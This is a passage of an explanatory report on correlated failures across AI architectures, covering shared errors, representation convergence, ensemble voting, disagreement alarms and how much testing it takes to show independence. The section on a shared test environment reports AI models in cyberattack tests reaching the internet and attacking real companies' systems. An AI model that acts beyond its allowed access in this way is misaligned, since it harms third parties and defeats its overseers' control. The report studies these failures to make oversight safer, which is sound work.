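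A neuromorphic backup for a large transformer would therefore currently have to be much smaller or use a very large number of chips. A much smaller model would probably make more mistakes of its own, as the SEW ResNet does on pictures. A compressed or converted copy of the large model would probably keep many of the original's mistakes. Apparently nobody has yet measured how often a language model running on a neuromorphic chip gets the same questions wrong as a transformer.

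## Why do different architectures come to fail alike?

A developer can replace attention with recurrence or spikes and still use the same training data, human labels, benchmarks and test tools. Any of these can cause two models to make errors on the same input. Few experiments vary one of them and hold the rest fixed, and most of those use small models or image classifiers. As a result, only some of the plausible causes are well established.

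### Inputs that are hard for any learner

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts shared failures whenever some inputs are harder than others, but it does not explain what makes them harder. An input can be hard for a neural network because it consists mostly of patterns that are rare in the training data. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) studied this in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* by training 20 copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, each on a different random selection of 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

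The researchers took the last layer before each network's answer and found the 50 directions in which its values varied most from picture to picture. They called each direction a feature, and treated features of different networks as the same if they rose and fell together. This left 680 distinct features, a few of them very common and most of them rare. The more pictures contained a feature, the more networks had learned it, and the pictures on which the networks were least confident contained more rare features.

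Jiang and colleagues turned these findings into a simple mathematical model with two labels. A network labels a picture correctly if it has learned at least one of the picture's features, and otherwise guesses. In the default settings of their simulation, 70% of pictures are of a common type. Each of these has 5 of the 20 common features for its label, and a network has learned 7 of the 20. The probability that it has learned none of the picture's five is

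(13 · 12 · 11 · 10 · 9) / (20 · 19 · 18 · 17 · 16) = 8.3%

The other 30% of pictures each have 10 of 180 rare features. A network has learned only 3 of those 180, so it recognises nothing in 84% of these pictures and has to guess. Since half of all guesses are right, these settings imply error rates of about 4% on common pictures, 42% on rare ones and 15.5% overall.

If two such networks failed independently, both would be wrong on 2.4% of pictures. In the simulation, the rare pictures are hard for both networks, which raises this rate to 5.4%. Shared features raise it further, to 9.7%, assuming that networks with features in common make the same guess 90% of the time.

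These numbers come from assumed settings, not measurements, and the experiment covers only one architecture. But if the model is right, how hard an input is depends on the training data as well as the input itself. A picture of a horse from an unusual angle may be hard only because the training data contains few like it, and a transformer trained on the same data would have just as few examples to learn from. Other inputs are hard because of how an architecture computes. A transformer fails on a long series of swaps that a suitable recurrent network can handle, so changing the architecture can help there.

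### Ambiguous tasks and wrong labels

Suppose 10% of the pictures in a test are so blurred that nobody can tell cats from dogs, and 70% of these show cats. No architecture can do better than answer "cat" for every blurred picture, because the pictures don't contain the information needed to tell the animals apart. Two models that do this and classify every other picture correctly will both be wrong on the same 3% of the test. Phi is then 1, although neither model has a defect.

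The mathematics is certain, but it is unclear how large the effect is in real tests. To estimate its size, researchers would need several independent human judgements of each input, and most benchmarks provide a single answer key.

Wrong labels in a test make models look more alike than they are, as the first section explained. Wrong labels in training data can cause different models to learn the same mistake, but only if the mislabelling is systematic. If annotators label a random 10% of wolves as dogs, a model can still learn the majority label and recognise wolves. If they label nearly every wolf without snow as a dog, any model that fits the training data well will do the same.

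Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with deliberately mislabelled pictures is good evidence that consistent labels can push different networks towards the same fragile features. But the researchers designed the labels to do this, and ordinary annotation mistakes may be far less consistent.

### Overlapping training data

Two models that learn from the same web pages can pick up the same false claim, and neither can learn a fact that the pages omit. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a general version of this idea in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their component-sharing hypothesis holds that if organisations build their systems from the same components, such as training data or a base model, the same people will tend to get bad results from all of them. They measured the effect with a ratio:

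share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

For models A and B in the first section, counting questions instead of people, the ratio is 12% divided by 4%, or 3. In Bommasani and colleagues' tests, sharing training data reliably increased the ratio. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task. In Kim and colleagues' regression, a shared developer increased agreement. This fits the hypothesis but cannot show which component is responsible.

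In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) approached the question from the viewpoint of insurers, who would have to pay if many systems failed at once. They gave several algorithms the same data on Californian house prices, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated. This is partly because they defined an error as the true price minus the estimate. If a district is expensive for a reason the data do not record, every model's estimate will be too low.

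Their image test avoids this problem and gives a different result. Two small convolutional networks, trained on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, made strongly correlated errors. But their errors correlated only weakly with those of simpler neural networks, decision-tree methods and logistic regression. So changing how a model computes reduced the overlap in errors even with identical training data. However, the researchers deliberately did not optimise the models' accuracy, and they used only 500 test pictures. More accurate models may differ less.

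Li and colleagues also kept the algorithm fixed and varied the input variables. They trained eight house-price models with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, leaving a different one of the eight variables out of each. Any two models therefore shared six variables, but some pairs were much more alike than others. The correlations were strongest among the four models that each lacked either house age, number of rooms, population or number of households. All four still had location and median income, which predicted prices best.

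This is the study's cleanest comparison, although shared gaps in the price data also inflate these correlations. It suggests that the amount of overlap between two datasets poorly predicts shared errors, because a few informative variables can dominate both models. Similarly, two language models could learn from mostly different documents and still repeat the same error on a subject that only a few sources cover.

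In the same paper, Li and colleagues report that errors were more widely correlated among language models they adapted to classify financial news. They attribute this to the models' shared transformer design. But the models were probably also pretrained on overlapping web text, and the sentiment of a news item is often debatable. Either could also explain the correlated errors, and the test cannot separate these explanations. It also includes no recurrent model for comparison.

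### Shared weights and training on another model's outputs

Copying weights is the best-established cause of shared failure. Converted spiking networks are the clearest example, since attacks built on the original networks fooled them almost every time.

A model can also inherit another model's errors without inheriting its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to reproduce the answers of a "teacher". The student can average out errors that vary at random, but a good student will learn a mistake that the teacher makes every time. Most of the error that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured on estimation questions was of this consistent kind.

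A student model can have any architecture, because it only needs the teacher's answers. A recurrent model trained on a transformer's answers and then used as its backup could therefore repeat the transformer's mistakes from the start. Goel and colleagues' training experiments show that larger models learn from a smaller model's labels. However, the experiments measured only the correct answers that the student gained. They did not measure inherited mistakes or test whether a recurrent model picks them up from a transformer.

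The effect of adapting one base model to different tasks is less clear. Li and colleagues adapted eight image models to four sets of pictures and compared their average error rates. Models built on the VGG networks made fewer errors than those built on the ResNets on every set, so a weak base model can produce several weak products. But because the four sets contain different pictures, we can't tell from these error rates whether two products fail on the same input. Among the text models, results on classifying news topics matched the pattern of the other three tasks less closely, which suggests that a base model's quality carries over better between similar tasks.

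### Selection on the same benchmarks

Developers train many versions of a model and keep those with high benchmark scores. Suppose a weakness affects 2% of real requests but none of the questions in a popular benchmark. Fixing it would not improve the score, so rival developers have little reason to look for it. The weakness can then remain in all their models, even if the architectures differ completely.

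Faults in the benchmark push models toward the same errors more directly. If the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, a model that has learned the wrong answers can score up to two percentage points higher than one that answers those questions correctly. When the best models are only a point or two apart, this difference may decide which version a developer releases.

Common benchmarks can also reduce shared errors by exposing a weakness that several models have. Whether they increase or reduce shared errors overall depends on what they leave out. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of common benchmarks by developing similar models with different benchmarks and measuring how much their errors overlap. The observation that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is compatible with benchmarks being a cause, but also with most of the other causes.

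### Convergence on similar internal features

Models might come to resemble one another internally even if they share no data or weights. Jiang and colleagues tested whether such resemblance goes with shared mistakes. For each pair of their 20 ResNet-18 networks, they counted the features in common and measured the percentage of mistakes on which both chose the same wrong label. That percentage was always above 35%. It would be about 1.7% if networks with a 15.5% error rate erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong labels. The lowest percentage among pairs with a given number of common features also rose almost steadily as that number increased.

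They then repeated the comparison with 24 different convolutional image architectures, including VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet, all trained on CIFAR-10. Pairs with more than 11 features in common tended to make many of the same mistakes. Pairs with 4 to 11 varied widely, and pairs with 1 to 3 mostly shared fewer mistakes. But the researchers warn that few shared features do not guarantee few shared errors, because networks can reach the same wrong label through different features.

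This is the most direct evidence on the link between features and ordinary errors, but it is correlational. Accurate networks tend to learn more similar features, so accuracy could account for part of the pattern. The method also matches features only if their values rise and fall together roughly linearly. Two networks that represent the same pattern may appear to have little in common if their features are related in a more complicated way.

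*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures, training goals and types of data differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows, and better models learn more about the world that produced them.

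A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two networks represent the same input with different numbers, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh and colleagues found each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks, calculated the fraction shared, and averaged it over all inputs. If two networks each list ten neighbours for a photograph and agree on six, the photograph's score is 0.6.

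Among 78 vision models with various architectures, those that solved more tasks were more alike on this measure. When the researchers compared pictures with their Wikipedia captions, language models that predicted text better also grouped items more as vision models did. Huh and colleagues suggest that few internal representations can serve many tasks, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They concede that different kinds of data can limit convergence, since touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

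Researchers have also tried to translate between models' embeddings. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another through a simple trained connection, and the combination still worked well. Moschella and colleagues (2022) needed no trained connection because they described each input by its similarity to other inputs, which let them combine a network that read English with one trained to work in French. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained translators between text models without matching pairs of embeddings. These models were all transformers, so the result does not extend to recurrent or spiking networks.

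Successful translation between two models' embeddings implies that the models arrange inputs in similar ways. If one model places a harmless request next to a dangerous one, the other may well do the same. But each model also turns its embedding into an answer, and the two can draw the line between "safe" and "dangerous" in different places, so translation alone doesn't measure how many failures they share.

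### Does the convergence survive better measurement?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. For two unrelated sets of random embeddings, with n inputs and d numbers per embedding, its simplest version gives a score of about

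d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for embeddings of 100 numbers and 0.5 for embeddings of 1,000. Larger models usually have longer embeddings, so they would look more alike even if they had nothing in common. The neighbour measure's chance level is k/(n − 1), about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, regardless of embedding length.

Depth also distorts these comparisons, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. If each unrelated pair had an independent 1% chance of a high score, even the 12-layer models would produce at least one high score 76% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is weaker, but it still favours deeper models.

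Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its embedding of a cat might be compared with the other model's embedding of a bridge. They recalculated the scores for many shuffles, choosing the best layers again each time, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared in CKA and other measures of overall structure. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other.

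Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the overall trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the neighbour and overall measures compare different things, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree on what the models converge towards. It adds that similarity scores depend on the inputs used for the comparison as well as on the models.

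*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection, arguing that some of the measured agreement may be chance correlation rather than a shared grasp of the world. It recommends studying what models use their representations for. This would also reveal more about failures, since two models may agree on which ordinary photographs are neighbours but disagree on the rare inputs that cause accidents.

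Convergence produces shared errors only if models converge on the same incomplete or distorted picture of the world, so the explanation again depends on the training data. If two models both learned a perfectly accurate picture, they would share only right answers. Angell and colleagues provide the best evidence that similar representations matter for failures. Beyond correlating similarity with the transfer of hostile prompts, they made models more similar through distillation on harmless prompts alone, and hostile prompts then transferred more often.

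### A shared test environment

A common cause can also lie outside the models. In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its Muse Spark models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Irregular, a contractor that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, ran the tests in both cases.

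The companies' accounts agree on the main cause. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Google also attributed its case to a fault in the test environment, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed a single issue behind these cases and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

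Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which its engineers invented a company for the models to attack, but the name matched a real internet domain. In a handful of runs, models with internet access mistook the real site for part of the exercise and attacked it. OpenAI (2026) gives a matching account and adds that its models had been told they had no internet access.

Irregular's post describes one site with the matching name and another with a similar name, but this does not explain how Gemini entered three companies' systems. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with the same root cause are still separate. The article also notes that Irregular gave no total. Reports give different dates for the other companies' cases.

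The incidents shared a root cause in the open connection, which exposed models from rival developers to the same hazard. Replacing a transformer with a recurrent network would not have closed that connection. The connection did not make every model misbehave, since Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

### Which causes a new architecture could remove

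This ranking starts with the cause of shared failures that a developer could reduce most by changing only the architecture and keeping the same data, labels, teacher models, benchmarks and test environment.

| Cause | What a new architecture could remove | Evidence that the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs | failures due to the way of computing, such as long series of swaps, but not those due to rare or missing information | strong, from theory and small experiments |
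| Similar internal features | possibly a large part in small models, probably less in very capable ones | moderate, but mostly correlational |
| Overlapping training data | some errors, if the new model learns different patterns from the same data, but not gaps or false claims | moderate |
| Copied weights or a common teacher | little, if the new model inherits the weights or learns from the same answers | strong for copied weights, weaker for common teachers |
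| Selection on the same benchmarks | almost nothing | weak, with no controlled test |
| Ambiguous tasks and wrong labels | nothing where the input does not contain the answer, and little where labels are consistently wrong | certain in principle, but of unknown size |
| A shared test environment | nothing | good for the Irregular cases, but with no estimate of how common such cases are |

Copied weights would rank much higher if the developer also trained the new model from scratch on human data, but training a second transformer from scratch would remove the copied weights just as well. The order of similar features and overlapping data is the least certain part of the ranking. Models often learn similar features from the same data, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of the two for transformers and recurrent networks.

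## Does combining different models still reduce failures?

Combining several models usually produces fewer failures than using the average model in the group. But the reduction is much smaller than if the models failed independently, and the best single model often does as well as the group. Almost all the language models in these studies are transformers, and none of the studies gives separate results for recurrent or spiking networks. The studies therefore show what designers gain by varying the developer, the training or the programming language, but provide little evidence about varying the architecture.

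### Programs written by coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and correct programs. They combined five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Each of the 69 combinations produced a version of the missile-launch program from the original specification. At least three of the models, from the Qwen 3.5 series, mix attention with recurrent layers, but the researchers did not compare architectures.

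As in the original experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced one that did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no program, 5 produced a program that crashed and 4 produced a program that gave wrong results. The researchers then ran the 48 accepted programs on one million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

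This ratio of 3.7 understates how strongly the programs' failures are related. One very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures. Without that program, we would expect about 31 shared failures if the programs failed independently, but the actual number would still be 429.

Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains them. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius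 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each. These are the failures per million inputs:

| | Single programs | Votes among three |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
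| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, apparently because of the circle mistake. A vote fails on all 419 if at least two of its three members have this fault, which is true of 31% of the groups, compared with 37.5% of single programs that have the fault. Voting therefore reduces the average number of failures from this fault by only one sixth, from 157 to 131. Other faults cause another 230 failures per program on average, mostly because of one very bad program, and voting removes almost all of these.

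Voting among these programs therefore mainly protected against choosing a bad one. Someone who already knew which programs were good would not have needed it, because 27 programs never failed, including all eleven accepted ones from OpenAI Codex. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that this technique is useful with coding agents. However, they tested only one specification and one program from each combination.

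### How far voting falls short of independence

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. They then let groups of three or five programs vote, and counted a group as reliable on a problem only if a majority of its members passed every test.

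To compare the result with independence, they calculated

share of possible gain = (vote − average member) / (vote if independent − average member)

where each term is a reliability between 0 and 1.

| Programs voting | Reliability | Share of possible gain | Same model only | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | | | |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

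These rounded figures suggest that independent failures would have given a reliability of roughly 0.93 with three programs and 0.95 with five. Using different models increased the share of the possible gain much more than anything else. Mixing programming languages raised that share from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompt styles raised it by only about 0.03.

The reliabilities may leave out the harder tests, since only about two thirds of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others. These harder tests are edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues report that failures overlap more on them, with an average score of 3.39 compared with 2.04 on ordinary tests. But their score is the phi correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it rises with T even if the overlap stays the same. With about 10 ordinary tests and 21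 edge cases per problem, the scores correspond to phi values of about 0.68 and 0.77, which is a much smaller difference. Both values describe only pairs of programs that each failed at least one test.

Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models in this study, the opposite of the trend on multiple-choice questions. This was partly because weaker models often made the same simple mistakes. On one problem, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them. The trend towards greater overlap among accurate models may therefore not apply to every task.

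Programs that fail on different tests can still have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On a problem about connections in a grid, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored its layout. The overlap in failed tests can therefore understate how much the programs have in common.

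GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were the most reliable pair of models when their programs were mixed, at 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, so adding the weaker model did not help. Other pairs gained more from voting. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in their failures, and groups that mixed their programs achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

### When the best model beats the vote

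Voting gives weak models as much influence as strong ones. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Someone who had to choose one of the 15 models without test results would, on average, have done better with a majority vote. The models averaged only 74.6%, and the vote did better than 11 of them. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. A vote weighted toward better models might have done better than the simple majority, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

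At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as evidence that the group collectively knows the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence of collective knowledge, and it isn't a realistic target for a better voting method.

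Models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is a more serious problem for voting because wrong answers often collect many votes. The figure may be somewhat inflated, though. If it is the share of mistaken models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, since they referred to a document the models had not received or to a court ruling issued after their training. Models can fail together on such questions without sharing a defect.

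A group of models can be equivalent to a much smaller number of independent ones. Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, asked five small transformers which of about 65,000 Linux software packages involve cryptography. The number of "yes" votes varied 3.1 times as much from package to package as it would have if the models had voted independently, so the five models were equivalent to 5 / 3.1, or about 1.6, independent ones.

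This calculation uses the models' votes but not whether those votes were correct. Five flawless models would always vote the same way, so the formula would count them as one. The figure of 1.6 therefore measures how much the models agreed, including on correct answers, not how often they made the same mistakes.

Hirsch and colleagues also checked 390 packages by hand. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the relevant packages and flags few irrelevant ones. At first the vote scored 0.72 and the best single model 0.77. After the researchers improved the prompt for each model and the handling of badly formatted answers, the vote scored 0.86 and the best single model 0.84.

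The vote's lead is small and may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers adjusted the prompts using the same 390 packages on which they measured the scores. They also chose equal numbers of packages for each count of "yes" votes from zero to five, so disputed packages made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full list, where the models mostly agreed.

### Choosing models by their joint errors

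Turkmen and colleagues prove that when a designer can combine only a few models, choosing the most accurate ones is best if the models fail independently, but can be a poor choice if their errors overlap.

Suppose five models answer the same 1,000 true-or-false questions. P makes 100 errors, and Q and R make 120 each. These three are all wrong on the same 80 questions, and their other errors don't overlap. S and T make 150 errors each, but their errors are independent of each other and of the other models' errors. A majority vote among the three most accurate models, P, Q and R, is wrong on 80 questions, while a vote among P, S and T is wrong on about 48.

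Turkmen and colleagues choose models one at a time, according to how much each would add to what the chosen models already reveal about the correct answer. They measure this in bits. If half the statements are true, knowing the answer to a question is worth exactly one bit. The score of a candidate is

new information = I(its answers; correct answers) − I(its answers; chosen models' answers) + I(its errors; chosen models' errors)

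where I is the mutual information of two quantities, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This version of the formula assumes that a model's errors do not depend on whether the statement is true or false.

P comes first, with 0.531 bits. For the second place, Q and S compare like this:

| Bits per question | Q | S |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the correct answer | 0.471 | 0.390 |
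| Minus overlap with P's answers | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| Plus overlap with P's errors | 0.221 | 0 |
| New information | 0.019 | 0.150 |

S adds almost eight times as much as Q, even though S makes more mistakes. T comes next because it adds 0.107 bits to P and S, while Q would add only 0.013 bits.

The last part of the formula counts overlapping errors in a model's favour because the middle part subtracts all overlap between answers, which is too much. Without the last part, an exact copy of P would score 0.531 − 1 = −0.469, although a copy cannot make the correct answer less certain. The last part adds 0.469, so the copy correctly scores zero.

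In real tests the gains were small. When twelve language models were tested on true-or-false versions of medical exam questions, the five most accurate models together had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 16.3% for the five chosen by this method. GPT-5-chat, the best single model, was wrong on about 16.9%, so combining the five most accurate models brought no improvement, perhaps because at least four came from OpenAI and made many of the same mistakes. The method chose two OpenAI models along with Qwen, Kimi and Gemini models.

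Choosing models mainly because they differ did not work well either. A simpler method that leaves out the last part of the formula had an error rate of about 17.3%. The second model it chose, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on only 66% of the questions. A model that is often wrong will easily differ from the others without being useful.

Adding models can also make the combination worse. Turkmen and colleagues' system looked up which verdict had been correct more often on earlier questions for each pattern of answers, rather than taking a simple majority. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 different patterns, but the system had only about 8,000 earlier questions to learn from, taken from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Many patterns were therefore rare or missing. The error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all thirteen.

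The same method could show whether a recurrent model is worth combining with a transformer, but nobody appears to have tried this. Falcon3-Mamba made more mistakes than its transformer counterpart, but its answers overlapped less with those of other developers' models, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether adding it would help.

### Training models to differ

Developers can also train the members of an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, to differ from one another, even if they all have the same architecture. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and the aim is usually to prevent an attack built on one member from also working on the rest.

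*Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) reviews several such methods. Tramèr and others (2018) proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which a model learns from pictures altered to fool other models. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) tried to reduce the overlap between the changes that fool each member of an ensemble. A 2020 method trains each member on pictures altered to fool the others, so that it learns to resist attacks that work on them.

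Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), works on the models' wrong answers. An image classifier gives every possible label a probability. All members should give the highest probability to the correct label, so ADP only pushes apart the probabilities they give to the other labels. During training, the ensemble minimises

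ordinary error − α · entropy − β · log(diversity)

where α and β determine how much each part counts. For two members, diversity is 1 − cos² of the angle between their lists of probabilities for the wrong labels. Suppose both see a cat. If both give all their remaining probability to "dog", the angle is zero and so is the diversity. If one gives it to "dog" and the other to "fox", the angle is 90 degrees and the diversity is 1. The entropy part keeps some probability on the wrong labels, since otherwise there would be nothing to push apart. The hope is that a change which makes one member see a dog will not mislead the other in the same way.

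*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that a later test, which gave the attack more steps, found ADP less robust than previously thought. As with attacks between architectures, a weak search had made the models look safer than they were.

Even perfect separation would give limited protection against an attacker who targets the whole ensemble, as the joint attack on a transformer and a spiking network suggests. If the smallest input changes that cross each model's decision boundary are equally large and at right angles to one another, a single change √N times as large crosses all N boundaries. For three models, that change is only 1.73 times as large, and the attacker needs to fool only two of them to win the vote.

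These training methods date from 2018 to 2020, and there appears to be no comparable test of an ensemble that combines transformers with recurrent networks. Such training might also reduce ordinary shared errors. Nogueira and colleagues suggest fine-tuning code-writing models to reduce these errors but have not tested it.

### Voting, alarms and standby models

A designer can use additional models to vote, to raise an alarm when two models disagree, or to take over when the main one fails. Models A and B from the first section show how much the benefit depends on this choice. Each gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 120 questions, and on 90 of these they choose the same wrong option.

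Voting requires a third model, C. Suppose C has the same error rate as A and B and shares 120 errors with each of them. If all three models fail on the same 120 questions, a majority is wrong on 120. If all three fail together on only 40, each pair also fails together on another 80, so a majority is wrong on 280. The vote would then fail more often than a single model, even though each pair shares 120 errors in both cases.

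B can instead be used only to raise an alarm when it disagrees with A. The two models give different answers on 190 questions, and A is wrong on 110 of these and right on 80. If a person resolves every disagreement correctly, only the 90 identical errors remain. That is fewer errors than the vote leaves in either case, but someone must check almost a fifth of the answers, or the system must have a safe action it can take in the meantime.

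Disagreement between programs can be a useful warning even when no one knows the correct answer. Ron and colleagues cite Valentin and others, who argue for using inconsistency between generated programs in this way. Suppose the main program in the missile experiment has the circle fault and a designer picks the second program at random from the other 47. There is a 36% chance (17/47) that the second program has the fault too, in which case the two agree on all 419 inputs and there is no warning. Otherwise they disagree on all 419. With free text, the system also needs a way to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. If another language model does this, it may share the errors it is supposed to find.

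A standby model helps only if something notices that the main model has failed. Software engineers have long used recovery blocks, in which a test checks the result of one program and the system switches to an alternative if the test fails. Suppose the test catches a share d of A's errors, never rejects a correct answer, and catches errors equally often whether or not B would also be wrong. The number of wrong answers is then

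200 − 80d

A perfect test leaves 120 errors, and a test that catches half leaves 160. A test that is not a learned model is more useful because it is less likely to miss the same errors. Nogueira and colleagues leave recovery blocks for future work, and there seems to be little direct evidence on standby language models.

This table shows what happens when the main model fails alone or together with one other model. The voting outcomes apply when the third model is right.

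| What goes wrong | Vote among three | Alarm on disagreement | Standby replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model crashes | works | works | works |
| The main model alone gives a plausible wrong answer | works | works if someone can resolve the disagreement | works only if a check notices the error |
| Two models give different wrong answers | produces no majority | works if someone can resolve the disagreement | fails |
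| Two models give the same wrong answer | fails | fails | fails |

A new architecture could therefore improve an alarm without making joint failures any rarer, as long as it changes which wrong answer the second model gives. This works only when more than one wrong answer is possible. If two models decide whether to allow or block a request, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, so the alarm misses every joint failure.

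## How could anyone show that two AI systems are independent enough?

Two AI systems are independent enough if they fail together no more often than their users can accept. Testing can show this for joint error rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Confirming much lower rates takes too many tests, and tests on ordinary inputs reveal little about how the systems would handle an attacker. Engineers have a stronger argument when the second system is a check simple enough to be free of faults, which a neural network practically never is.

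### How many tests it takes

Suppose two systems each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in a million. The direct way to show this is to run both systems on n inputs and count the joint failures. With a joint error rate of q, the probability of seeing none is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Testers can claim with 95% confidence that two systems' joint error rate is below q if they run about 3/q inputs without a joint failure, because a rate of q or higher would produce that result at most 5% of the time. For a rate of one in a million, they need about three million inputs. If one joint failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million.

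Even a pair with a joint error rate of exactly one in a million would probably not pass, because it would average three joint failures in three million inputs and have only a 5% chance of none. To have a 90% chance of passing, a pair would need a joint error rate of about 1 in 28 million.

Running the second system only on inputs that the first gets wrong would save testers little work. They would need 3,000 such inputs, and the second system would have to get every one right. To find those inputs, they would still have to run the first system on three million inputs and know the correct answer to each.

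Disproving independence takes far fewer test inputs than proving it. If the phi correlation between the two systems' errors is 0.1, both fail on about 1 input in 10,000. A test of 30,000 inputs then has a 95% chance of showing at least one joint failure, compared with 3% if the failures are independent.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible for error rates down to about 1 in 10,000. They require that each kind of input be as common in the test as in real use, and that testers can reliably tell whether an output is correct.

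### What tests on ordinary inputs leave out

A test result applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose two driving systems both misread road signs in freezing fog, which affects 1 input in 10 million where the company tests them. Three million tests have a 74% chance of including no such input. If the company then expands to a region where freezing fog affects 1 input in 1,000, both systems will fail together on 1 input in 1,000 there, a thousand times the rate the company claimed, even though neither system has changed.

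An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Tests on unaltered photographs would not have revealed how easily a joint attack could fool both a transformer and a spiking network.

The result also applies only to the versions tested. If a developer retrains either model, the new pair may share different errors.

### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

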